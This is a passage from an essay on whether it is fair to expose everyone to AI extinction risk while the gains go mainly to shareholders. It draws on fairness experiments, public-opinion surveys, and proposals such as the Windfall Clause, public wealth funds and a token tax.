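The United Nations panel of 40 scientists and other experts from every region calls distribution the core unresolved economic question. It warned in July 2026 that AI could widen inequality, displace workers and shift wealth from labour to capital unless societies invested in skills, infrastructure and labour-market institutions. The panel also thinks the potential benefits are enormous. Guterres was blunter in Shanghai that month, saying AI could bring "greater inequalities, greater divides in income, in opportunity, in security".

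The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues included a similar worry, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", among its 24 risks. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew well, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Result |
|---|---|
| Average severity, with no new safeguards | 3.47 out of 5 |
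| Rank among the 24 risks | 4th |
| Probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, with no new safeguards | 18% (95% interval: 12 to 25%) |
| The same, with practical and cost-effective safeguards | 11% |
| Experts who chose it as one of their three main concerns | 23.5% |

The top three risks all scored 3.49, so their ranking means very little. Only AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks worried more experts. The experts also agreed that ordinary AI users were extremely vulnerable to this risk.

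The item behind the 18 percent combines unfair distribution with concentrated power, so the figure is not the chance that AI's benefits will go mainly to a few people. An expert who feared dictatorship could give the item a high score without thinking about income. "Catastrophic" could mean a worldwide collapse of democracy as well as deaths or financial losses, and different experts may have had different outcomes in mind. The result shows that specialists take the problem seriously, but we can't use it to estimate how large the smallholder's share will be.

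Large companies rarely mention power centralization or inequality as risks of AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri et al.) examined 539 public documents, including annual reports from every company studied, from the world's 100 most valuable listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model classified passages about AI against the same 24 risks, and people checked every classification. None of the 200 companies acknowledged power centralization. Of the largest 100, 3 acknowledged inequality and unemployment, while 41 acknowledged that AI could discriminate against people.

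This silence is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. Companies use annual reports mainly to tell shareholders what might cost them money, and a company's growing power over a market is usually good news for shareholders. The sample also left out developers that had no public shares at the time, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan reports that when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, it warned investors of "existential risks to society" and promised an "age of miracles". Still, 13 of the largest 100 companies develop general-purpose AI, including Google's parent company and Meta, and none of them acknowledged that the gains from AI might be unfairly distributed.

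### What the smallholder can count on

There is good evidence that ownership of the leading AI companies, income from selling their models, and the computers that run them are all highly concentrated. AI use is widespread, though less so in poor countries, so the LessWrong author's claim that the upside won't be shared is too strong as a description of the present. But the author was writing about superintelligence, where the important gains are higher wages and better medicine, and these are still mostly forecasts.

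At a 5 percent risk of extinction, the smallholder breaks even if success adds about 1.6 units to her well-being of 30, an improvement of a little over 5 percent. A reliable treatment for malaria or a lasting rise in her income could easily provide that much, but a somewhat better chatbot in a language she doesn't speak would not. The present pattern of ownership doesn't guarantee her even this small share of the gains.

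## What people judge fair when risks and benefits are divided

Many of the arguments for the smallholder assume that most people would see something wrong with her position. Researchers can test whether people judge a danger together with its benefits or consider only how evenly the danger is spread. In studies since the early 1980s, few of them about AI, they have asked people to choose between hypothetical disasters and, more recently, to divide real money after a gamble.

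### Choosing between deaths

An early test of Keeney's idea that people prefer balanced risks came from Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*. They compared the certain loss of one life in a population, before anyone knows whose, with a small independent risk to every member. For 100 people, the options look like this:

| | Nobody dies | Exactly one dies | Two or more die |
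|---|---|---|---|
| One person, not yet identified, will certainly die | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each person has an independent 1% risk | 37% | 37% | 26% |

The expected number of deaths is one in both rows. Under Keeney's theory, someone who wants balanced risks should choose the independent risks. Most respondents tended to prefer the other option, showing catastrophe aversion.

This is less of a problem for the equal-exposure view than it seems, because if chance picks the victim, each of the 100 people has a 1 percent risk in both rows. The respondents were rejecting the wider spread in the number of deaths, not equal exposure, and would presumably have liked a 1 percent chance that all 100 die together least of all. But the choice involved only deaths, so we can't tell from it whether benefits would have changed anyone's mind.

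In 1988 Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin surveyed Americans about similar life-and-death choices. Bian and Keller compared the answers with those of Chinese students and junior professionals in *Chinese and Americans agree on what is fair* (1999). The two groups had similar ideas of what was fair, but only the Americans' choices matched those ideas. Bian and Keller think culture probably explains the difference, partly because middle-aged Chinese professionals differed more from the Americans than young Chinese students did.

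The result also matters for research on attitudes to AI. People can think one option is fairer and still choose another because they also care about other things, so someone who votes to go ahead with a dangerous AI project does not necessarily think it is fair.

### Two communities and a hazardous site

*Fair processes for societal decisions involving distributional inequalities* (Keller and Sarin, 1995) covers benefits as well as risks. Its participants, psychology undergraduates and graduate business students, chose among many possible sites for a hazardous facility. Each site gave two communities different risks and benefits, and the communities also differed in how much they liked each site. Some participants decided alone as arbitrators. Others negotiated in pairs, with one person representing each community, or sat in threes as a siting jury.

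The arbitrators tended to balance the risks and benefits between the communities. The negotiators and juries gave more weight to the communities' preferences. Whatever their role, the psychology students paid more attention to risks and benefits, and the business students paid more attention to preferences.

Suppose a town with high unemployment wants an incinerator for the jobs, while a richer town nearby wants neither the jobs nor the smoke. An arbitrator might look for a site between them that divides the jobs and smoke equally. Negotiators might instead put it in the poorer town and leave both towns happier. Neither town would prefer the other's share, so this arrangement would pass the envy test even though the risks are unequal.

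The arbitrators balanced benefits as well as risks, which is some evidence for the package view. But the task presented both to everyone, so it doesn't show whether people would think of the benefits unprompted, or whether they would call an equal risk unfair because only one community profited from it. And AI developers can't look for a willing town, because a risk of human extinction isn't confined to one place. People negotiating over it could bargain only about its size and who gets the gains.

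### Choosing a common fate for other people

Rohde and Rohde (2015), in *Managing social risks*, used real money rather than hypothetical questions. They recruited 55 undergraduates in Rotterdam, all but three of them economics students, and asked each to choose how to distribute risks among ten other participants. The chooser's own pay was fixed at 7.50 euros, so selfishness couldn't affect the choice.

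In one version, each of the ten could receive either 10 or 5 euros. The chooser could give each person a separate draw with even chances, or hold one draw that gave all ten the same amount. The chooser could also pick five winners, either at random or by student number, or give everyone 7.50 euros for certain. Rohde and Rohde repeated the choices with two other pairs of amounts and combined the results.

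| Choice between | Share choosing the first | Share choosing the second |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draws or one common draw | 58% | 42% |
| Separate draws or a fixed number of random winners | 73% | 27% |
| One common draw or a fixed number of random winners | 61% | 39% |
| Random winners or winners picked by student number | 68% | 32% |
| One common draw or the same sum for everyone | 44% | 56% |

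The common draw is the closest option here to an AI catastrophe, because everybody does well or badly together. Participants preferred it to a guaranteed split into winners and losers, but liked it slightly less than separate draws. They also preferred a certain sum to the common draw, though that difference could be due to chance. A simple dislike of inequality doesn't explain this order, since the common draw always leaves people equal and separate draws usually don't. Rohde and Rohde suggest that it may reflect a reluctance to be responsible for what happens to others.

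Their participants' preference for separate draws over a fixed number of losers also seems to conflict with the catastrophe aversion that Hammerton and his colleagues found, perhaps because people feel differently about deaths and euros. In the Rotterdam experiment, the worst outcome for any of the ten was to receive 4 euros on top of a 5-euro fee, so a majority for the common draw there is very little evidence of how people judge a common risk of death.

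The choice between random winners and student numbers is more useful because it is almost exactly Diamond's choice between tossing a coin and giving the good to A. About two-thirds of the answers agreed with his view that people should have equal prospects. But money was the only thing at stake, so participants who equalised the risk also equalised the whole package of risks and benefits. The smallholder's complaint arises because the risk is shared equally but the benefits are not.

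### Dividing the money after a gamble

Other researchers study whether someone who comes out of a gamble richer than another person may keep the difference if both had the same opportunities. In 2013 Alexander Cappelen and colleagues published an experiment on this conflict between fairness ex ante and fairness ex post. *Social Risk, Fairness Types, and Redistribution* (Bortolotti, Kölle and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to risks that depend on another person.

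The study had 2,152 participants, but most of them only produced the inequalities for others to judge. In the main experiment, 719 Americans recruited online chose between a safe 100 tokens and a gamble that paid either 300 or nothing. The judges were 353 students in Cologne, who received a flat fee. Each saw pairs of gamblers and could move tokens from one to the other.

In one version, a computer decided the outcome of the gamble. In a second, the computer still decided, but a third person received 600 tokens if the gambler got nothing. In a third version, that person chose whether to share the money or keep it all.

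Most judges followed one of four patterns. The next table compares the version where only chance mattered with the one where another person decided.

| Type of judge | What the judge does | Chance decides | Another person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | Leaves the earnings alone | 28% | 16% |
| Choice egalitarian | Equalises only if both made the same choice | 37% | 18% |
| Insurer | Equalises only if one of them got nothing | 17% | 32% |
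| Egalitarian | Always equalises | 15% | 21% |
| Other | No clear pattern | 3% | 14% |

Cappelen and his colleagues had already identified libertarians, egalitarians and choice egalitarians. The insurer is the new type.

Suppose two people take the same gamble, and one wins 300 tokens while the other gets nothing. A choice egalitarian, an insurer and an egalitarian would all split the tokens equally. These three types made up 69 percent of the judges when chance decided. So most of these students did not think that equal chances entitled the winner to keep everything. A defender of equal exposure can accept this, because she also treats the division of gains as a separate question, but it is harder to accept for someone who says that a fair gamble makes any result fair.

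Judges also redistributed more when a person was responsible for the bad luck. Bortolotti and colleagues measured inequality on a scale from 0, where both gamblers have the same, to 1, where one has everything. Judges reduced the average from 0.83 to 0.52 when only chance mattered, 0.48 when chance also affected a third person, and 0.41 when the third person decided. In the last version, judges intervened more often but did not move more money each time. The odds of winning made no consistent difference, so people who had gambled on a 25 percent chance got about as much help as those who had gambled on a 75 percent chance.

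If this attitude carries over to AI, people may have more sympathy for victims of a company's decision than for victims of an accident of nature. But the gamblers in the experiment chose their risk, unlike the smallholder. The judges also had no power over the third person's money, so when he kept all 600 tokens, they could compensate the gambler only at another gambler's expense. They could not make the transfer that matters most in the AI case, from the person who profits from a risk to the person who bears it.

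What people judge fair also depends on when they are asked. In an experiment by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, participants most often picked the option that was fair ex ante when they chose beforehand, then switched to the one that was fair ex post once they knew the outcome. People who accept an unequal AI gamble today might likewise want to divide the winnings if it succeeds.

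### What people expect from AI

Surveys about AI cover far more people than these experiments, but their questions are vaguer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly selected participants. In a Pew survey from June 2026, 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. Questions without a middle answer drew more positive replies, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

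Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to asking whether the risk is worth taking. In September, 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

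These answers give some support to Häggström's guess that ordinary people would refuse the gamble, at least in the United States. But a respondent who is "somewhat concerned" might put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or at 20 percent. The answers also don't show why people support slower development. They may think the risk is too large for anyone to take, or they may expect to gain little from AI themselves.

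Many American workers expect others to get the benefits of AI. In a survey by Ipsos and an advocacy group, 51 percent said AI at work would benefit only or mostly business owners and executives, and 6 percent said most or all of the benefits would go to workers (Groundwork Collaborative, *AI at Work*, 2026). One in seven thought nobody would benefit. Almost half of workers with a degree thought AI would improve their own job, compared with 19 percent of those with a high school education.

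Opinion of AI is much more favorable outside the West. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked. Diego-Rosell (2026) adds in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that worry was high in Western countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes another international survey, in which views of AI's effect on society were most negative in the United States and Canada and most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

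The week before Gallup published its results, Pew released a more pessimistic survey of 37 countries. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports that more people expected AI to eliminate jobs than to create them, and that respondents were pessimistic about economic inequality. Both surveys can be right, because Gallup asked how people feel about AI and Pew asked what they think it will do to the economy. Someone can enjoy using AI and still expect it to make her country less equal. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) likewise describes excitement and nervousness as almost equally common worldwide and often present in the same people.

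Bostrom and Jones both argue that people with less have more reason to gamble on a large improvement. The optimism in poorer countries fits this argument only loosely, because nobody asked these respondents to weigh their hopes against a chance of extinction.

The fullest evidence on who expects to gain from AI comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, which reports an online survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. Among financially comfortable respondents, 59 percent believed AI's benefits would reach them personally, compared with 40 percent of those who were struggling. Yet respondents in sub-Saharan Africa were the most hopeful about their region, and 80 percent said it would likely benefit.

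The Collective Intelligence Project also asked people why AI's benefits should be shared. The most common reason, which 46 percent gave, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge, much as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue. Another 32 percent saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13 percent as payment for personal data. None of these reasons concerns the danger AI poses to people. Respondents might still accept that danger as a reason for sharing, but the link between risk and reward, which is central to the smallholder's complaint, may not be what people think of first.

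The sample also poorly represented villages like hers. Two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, most lived in cities, and all had reliable internet access. A smallholder in the same country could have very different hopes.

### An experiment that could separate the positions

None of these surveys varied who would receive AI's gains and then measured whether people accepted the risk. Even strong support for sharing the gains doesn't show whether sharing would make people accept the risk. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that most Americans in one survey would make AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. Some of them may think the fund would make the risk acceptable, while others may want both the money and a ban on superintelligence.

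A researcher could test how gains affect people's judgments of fairness by describing the same 5 percent risk of extinction to three groups and changing only the gains. The next table shows how a supporter of each view would judge the risk.

| If AI succeeds | Equal exposure is enough | The whole package must be fair | Everyone must gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's well-being rises by 10% | Fair | Fair | Fair |
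| Yours rises by 10%, and shareholders' doubles | Fair | Unfair | Fair |
| Yours stays the same, and shareholders' doubles | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |

A rise of 10 percent has a break-even risk of about 9 percent, so respondents in the first two groups would still expect to gain. If approval were lower in the second group than in the first, people would be objecting to the shareholders' larger share, since their own prospects would be the same. If approval fell only in the third group, people would care mainly about their own gains. To test whether people want a say in the decision, the researcher could tell half of each group that most of the world's population had agreed to the project.

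The experiment would be limited because people find small probabilities hard to imagine and nobody could attach real stakes to the answers. The researcher would also have to ask separately whether the arrangement was fair and whether it should go ahead, because Bian and Keller's respondents sometimes gave different answers to the two questions.

### What public opinion can settle

Public opinion matters most directly to those who think people exposed to a risk must have a say in it. Polls are a poor substitute for a vote, because respondents answer in seconds and may know little about the alternatives. But polls can show that a developer is wrong to assume people agree.

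People's opinions are also evidence of how plausible a theory is. Philosophers often argue from a case in which they expect readers to share their reaction, and an experiment can check whether readers do. The Rotterdam students mostly shared Diamond's reaction. If nearly everyone still rejects a theory's conclusion after careful thought, its defenders need a very good argument. Killing 97 percent of humanity for the sake of the rest is probably a conclusion that nearly everyone would reject in this way.

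Such evidence can't settle what is fair. The participants in Andreoni's experiment changed their minds when the outcome became known, and we can't tell which of their two judgements was correct by counting how many people held each. Large majorities have also been wrong about fairness, for instance when they thought women should not vote. A judgement about AI may also depend on a factual mistake. Someone who calls the arrangement fair because she expects a cure for her illness might change her mind if she learned that she could never afford it.

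Popular support is a similarly limited guide to policy. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports how the public rates 79 economic policies for an age of AI, and warns that the most popular may not be the best.

Self-interest is especially hard to remove when people judge a risk of human extinction, because everyone who answers has their own life at stake and some also own shares. By contrast, Bortolotti and colleagues could pay each judge a flat 10 euros, so that the judge had nothing to gain from the decision.

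## Whether sharing the gains would make the risk fair

Giving the smallholder more of the gains seems a simple remedy for her complaint. In the invented example she needs very little, and the shareholder would barely miss it. Making sure the payment reaches her is harder, and some people would object to the arrangement even if it did.

### Paying people whom the catastrophe would kill

Compensation usually comes after the harm, but human extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. A developer can therefore compensate people for bearing this risk only in advance, or later if the catastrophe never happens.

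A payment in advance would have to be worth 0.55 units to the smallholder. A payment made only after success would have to be worth about 0.58 units, so her gain from success would be 31.58 units instead of 31.

Advance payment doesn't require her to trust anyone. But developers haven't yet earned most of the gains, so they would have to borrow against a success that may never come. Most proposals therefore rely on payment after success. This can make the gamble worth taking, but it compensates no one if the catastrophe happens.

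### A transfer of two units

Suppose the shareholder gives the smallholder 2 units if AI succeeds. The risk of catastrophe is still 5 percent.

| | Success level, before and after the transfer | Net prospect, before and after | Break-even risk after the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | 120 → 118 | +34 → +32.1 | 32% |
| Employee | 66 → 66 | +2.7 → +2.7 | 9% |
| Smallholder | 31 → 33 | −0.55 → +1.35 | 9% |

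Everyone now has a positive net prospect. The smallholder's break-even risk has tripled and matches the employee's, because success would raise each one's level by 10 percent. The shareholder still receives 89 percent of the total expected gain.

People who think equal exposure is enough to make the risk fair believe the transfer makes no difference to its fairness. They may welcome the transfer because it helps a poor farmer, but they would welcome it for the same reason if the shareholder had made his money from shoes rather than AI.

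People who judge the whole package see the transfer as an improvement. It meets Hansson's demand for advantage, but the smallholder gets less than 4 percent of the total gain and would still prefer the shareholder's package to her own. For all three to expect the same gain of 12.05 units, success would have to bring them about 97, 76 and 44 units. The shareholder would then give up 23 units instead of 2.

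Supporters of mutual advantage would call the new arrangement fair, at least if they compare it with a world without advanced AI. The smallholder can now expect 31.35 units with faster AI, compared with 30.49 with slower AI. The transfer does not help the employee, who still expects to lose 1.65 units from the faster version.

The transfer gives the smallholder a good reason to agree to the risk, but nobody has yet asked her, which matters to those who think the people exposed to it should have a say.

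### Promises by companies

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the best-known plan for sharing AI profits. AI companies would promise to give away part of any enormous profits, and would make that promise before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such sums. One reason O'Keefe and colleagues give is that if a few companies kept the windfall, humanity at large "will have borne the risk" without sharing in the reward.

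The clause works like an income tax, except that its brackets depend on a company's profits as a share of world output.

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits within the bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes 5 trillion dollars in profit in 2060, when the world produces 268 trillion. It would owe 1 percent of its profits between 0.268 and 2.68 trillion dollars, and 20 percent of the 2.32 trillion above that. The total is 488 billion dollars, but the company would keep more than 90 percent of its profits.

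The promise is cheap to make early. If the company has a 1 percent chance of such success, and future payments count for 10 percent less each year, the expected cost today is about 650 million in 2010 dollars. The largest corporate donor of 2015 gave 414 million in cash, in the same dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues think the low expected cost also makes the clause legal in the United States, where directors may give away a company's money within reason. However, the promise may be very expensive to keep if the company does succeed.

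The Windfall Trust is a proposed fund that would manage the money. The Future of Life Institute describes it as belonging to all of humanity, with a share for everyone born on Earth. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* adds that it would pay a basic income to the poorest people first, which would help the smallholder. But both describe a trigger of company profits of around 1 percent of world output, and the Future of Life Institute notes that even the most profitable company is hundreds of billions of dollars short of that.

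The largest existing scheme is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its interests in the company were worth about 167 billion dollars at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation made grants of about 41 million dollars that year, or half a cent for each person alive. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), reports that the foundation has approved another 1 billion dollars in the past eight months. If the foundation sold everything at the 2025 valuation and divided the money equally among everyone alive, each person would get a one-time payment of about 21 dollars.

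### Public funds and taxes

OpenAI has also proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and businesses that use AI. The fund could pay the returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. Policymakers and companies would still have to work out how to finance the fund, and OpenAI describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

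Bernie Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would require companies with more than 200 million dollars a year in AI receipts to issue new shares until the government held half of the total. Each year, 5 percent of the fund's value would go to direct payments and to services such as health care and housing for people in the United States.

Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, puts the fund's holdings at 7 trillion dollars. Five percent of that each year is 350 billion dollars, or roughly 1,000 dollars for each American, which is what Alaska's oil fund paid each resident in 2025. If the money were divided among everyone alive, each person would get about 44 dollars a year. If it went only to the poorest tenth of humanity, who live on less than 3 dollars a day, each would get about 440 dollars.

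Sanders's bill declares that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but it makes no payments outside the United States. In the invented example, the bill is like giving the shareholder's 2 units to the employee. Her net prospect would rise to +4.6, while the smallholder's would remain at −0.55.

Other politicians have proposed similar ideas for their own countries. Donald Trump wants Americans to have a stake in AI companies, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan 2026) found in June that no legal mechanism for this existed. The British MP Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne 2026).

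A tax on AI use could raise money for more countries. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process and that developers bill for. At a rate of 10 percent, each dollar's worth of tokens would raise 10 cents for the government of the country where the user is. The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens and report the tax. Small AI companies and anyone selling AI services to other businesses would not have to pay.

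A country's revenue from the tax would depend on how much people there paid for AI. If customers in the smallholder's country spent 10 million dollars a year on it, the tax would raise only 1 million. Developers might also raise their prices, and Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that this could drive away users who can barely afford AI. Auditors also have no reliable way to check token counts from outside, and a business could avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

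Governments and companies could also share the technology itself. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention open research and models, free services, provision by states and coordinated global action, but they don't set out a detailed plan. They think technology can help where money does not, partly because overseas aid often comes with conditions. They also point out that the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises a right to share in the benefits of science.

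The Asilomar AI Principles include a similar commitment, that AI should benefit as many people as possible. The psychologist Joshua Greene explained it as telling whoever gets the technology first that "It's not yours", before anyone knows who that will be (quoted by Conn, 2018, in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*). But "as many people as possible" need not mean everyone, and the philosopher Patrick Lin worried that this way of thinking could justify severely harming a small group if enough other people gained.

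### Shares for anyone who can buy them

Bostrom has suggested an "open global investment" model, in which private companies develop advanced AI, and people and governments around the world can buy shares in those companies. Households in Chen's model can't buy such shares, so this would help them.

But people who buy shares are not being compensated, because they pay a price that already reflects the profits other investors expect, while the founders keep what they have already gained. One Anthropic share cost 83 dollars at the offer price, about four weeks' income for someone living on 3 dollars a day.

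Some critics also think the model legitimises the claims of founders and early investors. One critic, who declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion, believes these people have made a catastrophe more likely and finds it hard to accept that they should get rich from doing so. A defender of the model replied that they had invested under the existing rules, and that the presumption should be against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax them, for instance with an extra 10 percent on incomes above $1 trillion. The model therefore allows sharing, but any money for the smallholder would come from the tax, and almost nobody would reach that threshold.

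The next table shows where the main plans stood in December 2026.

| Plan | Who pays | Who receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause and Windfall Trust | AI companies with enormous profits | Everyone, starting with the poorest | Proposed |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation, from its stake in OpenAI | Organisations it chooses | Exists |
| Sanders's public fund | AI companies, in new shares | People in the United States | Proposed |
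| Token tax | AI companies, and perhaps users through higher prices | Governments of countries where people use AI | Proposed |
| Open global investment | Investors, who buy their own shares | Anyone who can afford to invest | Partly exists, since Anthropic's shares are on public sale |

### Whether anyone would keep the promise

OpenAI's history shows that a promise to share can change before the windfall arrives. OpenAI (2019) announced that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and that its nonprofit would own everything above that cap. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion.

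In May 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would switch to ordinary shares. In a letter published by OpenAI (2025), he wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". The company completed the change that October, when the nonprofit's stake was worth about 130 billion dollars, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025).

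Whether the new arrangement is worse for the public depends on how much the company is worth. Suppose the caps would have limited investors to 100 billion dollars in total, and the nonprofit now has a quarter of the shares instead. If the company were worth 80 billion dollars, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but its shares would be worth 20 billion. If the company were worth 10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received 9.9 trillion under the caps, but its shares would be worth only 2.5 trillion. The public loses most from the switch if AI succeeds spectacularly, which is when people like the smallholder could have collected the most.

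OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might update the structure, so changing it was not a clear breach. But investors had a reason to want the change long before there was any windfall. SoftBank could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if the conversion had failed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. Public officials seem to have protected the nonprofit better than the original promise did. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Altman planned in 2024 to remove the nonprofit's control, but the nonprofit remained in charge after the attorneys general of Delaware and California became involved.

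A written contract might not guarantee payment either. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post by a law student, considers what would happen in an English court. A developer on the verge of success might owe, say, 100 billion dollars under the contract. If it broke the contract and fought the case with a 30 percent chance of having to pay in full, its expected cost would be 30 billion dollars plus legal fees. Judges might dismiss a future windfall as "remote speculation" until it was too late, and the developer could sell its technology to a buyer who had never signed the clause.

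The student recommends basing the clause on shares, because English courts are more willing to make a company hand over a unique class of shares than to enforce a promise to pay money. Transferring the shares at the start, as Sanders's bill would require, would be safer still.

No court could force the United States or China to share its gains with a farmer abroad. Smaller countries may also find it hard to tax AI. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened retaliatory tariffs. Irwin and colleagues expect that token taxes could meet the same resistance, so they suggest that groups of countries act together. They also want governments to pass the tax early, because a state funded by AI revenue may lose its reason to look after its citizens, as some oil states have. But a government that no longer needs its citizens could also repeal the tax.

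The smallholder can allow for broken promises by asking for a larger payment. If AI succeeds, she needs an expected payment of 0.58 units to break even. A promise of 2 units is enough if she thinks there is at least a 29 percent chance that someone will keep it. If she thinks the chance is 10 percent, she needs a promise of 5.8 units.

### The effect on risk-taking

Sharing the gains could also reduce the danger. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) points out that most of the harm from human extinction falls on other people, so anyone who risks it for private gain will take more risk than is best for society. In one example, a person deciding whether to release the largest AI model yet thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it threatens humanity. They care about humanity's future, but cancelling the project would badly damage their career,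 so they still have a reason to go ahead.

In the invented example, cutting the shareholder's success level from 120 to 90 lowers his break-even risk from 33 to 11 percent. The transfer of 2 units lowers it only to 32 percent. A payment can therefore compensate the smallholder but barely reduce the risk the shareholder would accept.

A larger transfer could also change his mind about speed. If he keeps all his gains, he prefers the faster version of AI, which gives him an expected 114 units, compared with 108.9 from the slower one. If a tax takes three-quarters of his gains from success, the faster version gives him an expected 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 units and the slower one 0.99 × 87.5 = 86.6, so he would rather wait.

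However, the people who receive the money may become willing to accept more risk. If the employee and the smallholder split 30 of the shareholder's units equally, success would bring the employee 81 units and the smallholder 46. Their break-even risks would rise to 26 and 35 percent, and the smallholder would then have reason to accept about three times as much danger as the shareholder. The gamble would be better for her, but developers could no longer count on her to object if it became more dangerous.

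Governments that own shares would face a similar temptation. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the American government a 5 percent stake. Abdullahi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that this could create a conflict of interest for regulators. With that stake, the government could lose money by delaying a dangerous model. Sanders's bill would at least allow the public's representatives on company boards to put safety ahead of profit, even at other shareholders' expense.

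A company that gives away its gains might also fall behind rivals that don't. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modeled companies racing to build transformative AI. In the model, companies benefited from joining a windfall clause in a wide range of scenarios and joined more often when the race was more dangerous. They rarely wanted to withdraw, even after learning how capable their rivals were. This is encouraging, but real companies, like OpenAI with SoftBank, also have to satisfy investors who can take their money elsewhere.

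### Buying acceptance from the poor

Even a reliable payment may be objectionable because it can be so small. As a rough illustration, suppose well-being is proportional to consumption. A person who lives on 3 dollars a day would break even at a 5 percent risk of death if success brought her another 58 dollars a year. An American who consumes 40,000 dollars a year would need about 2,100 dollars. A developer who paid everyone just enough could therefore buy the poorer person's acceptance for less than 3 percent of the American's price, even though both ran the same risk.

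Companies might also use payments to win over voters in rich countries. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, among other things. An annual cheque for $1,000 might persuade Americans to stop demanding safeguards, even though, by the official valuation that Jones uses, avoiding even a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American.

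But the smallholder would face the same 5 percent risk even if she refused the money. A poor worker who turns down a dangerous job, by contrast, avoids the danger, and a law against such jobs may protect him. If governments banned the payment but allowed the project, the smallholder would again have an expected loss of 0.55 units, and the shareholder would be 1.9 units better off.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to let developers buy permission, but it is little reason to leave her unpaid. They could pay her whether she votes for or against the project, and base the amount on what AI earns instead of on the least she would accept.
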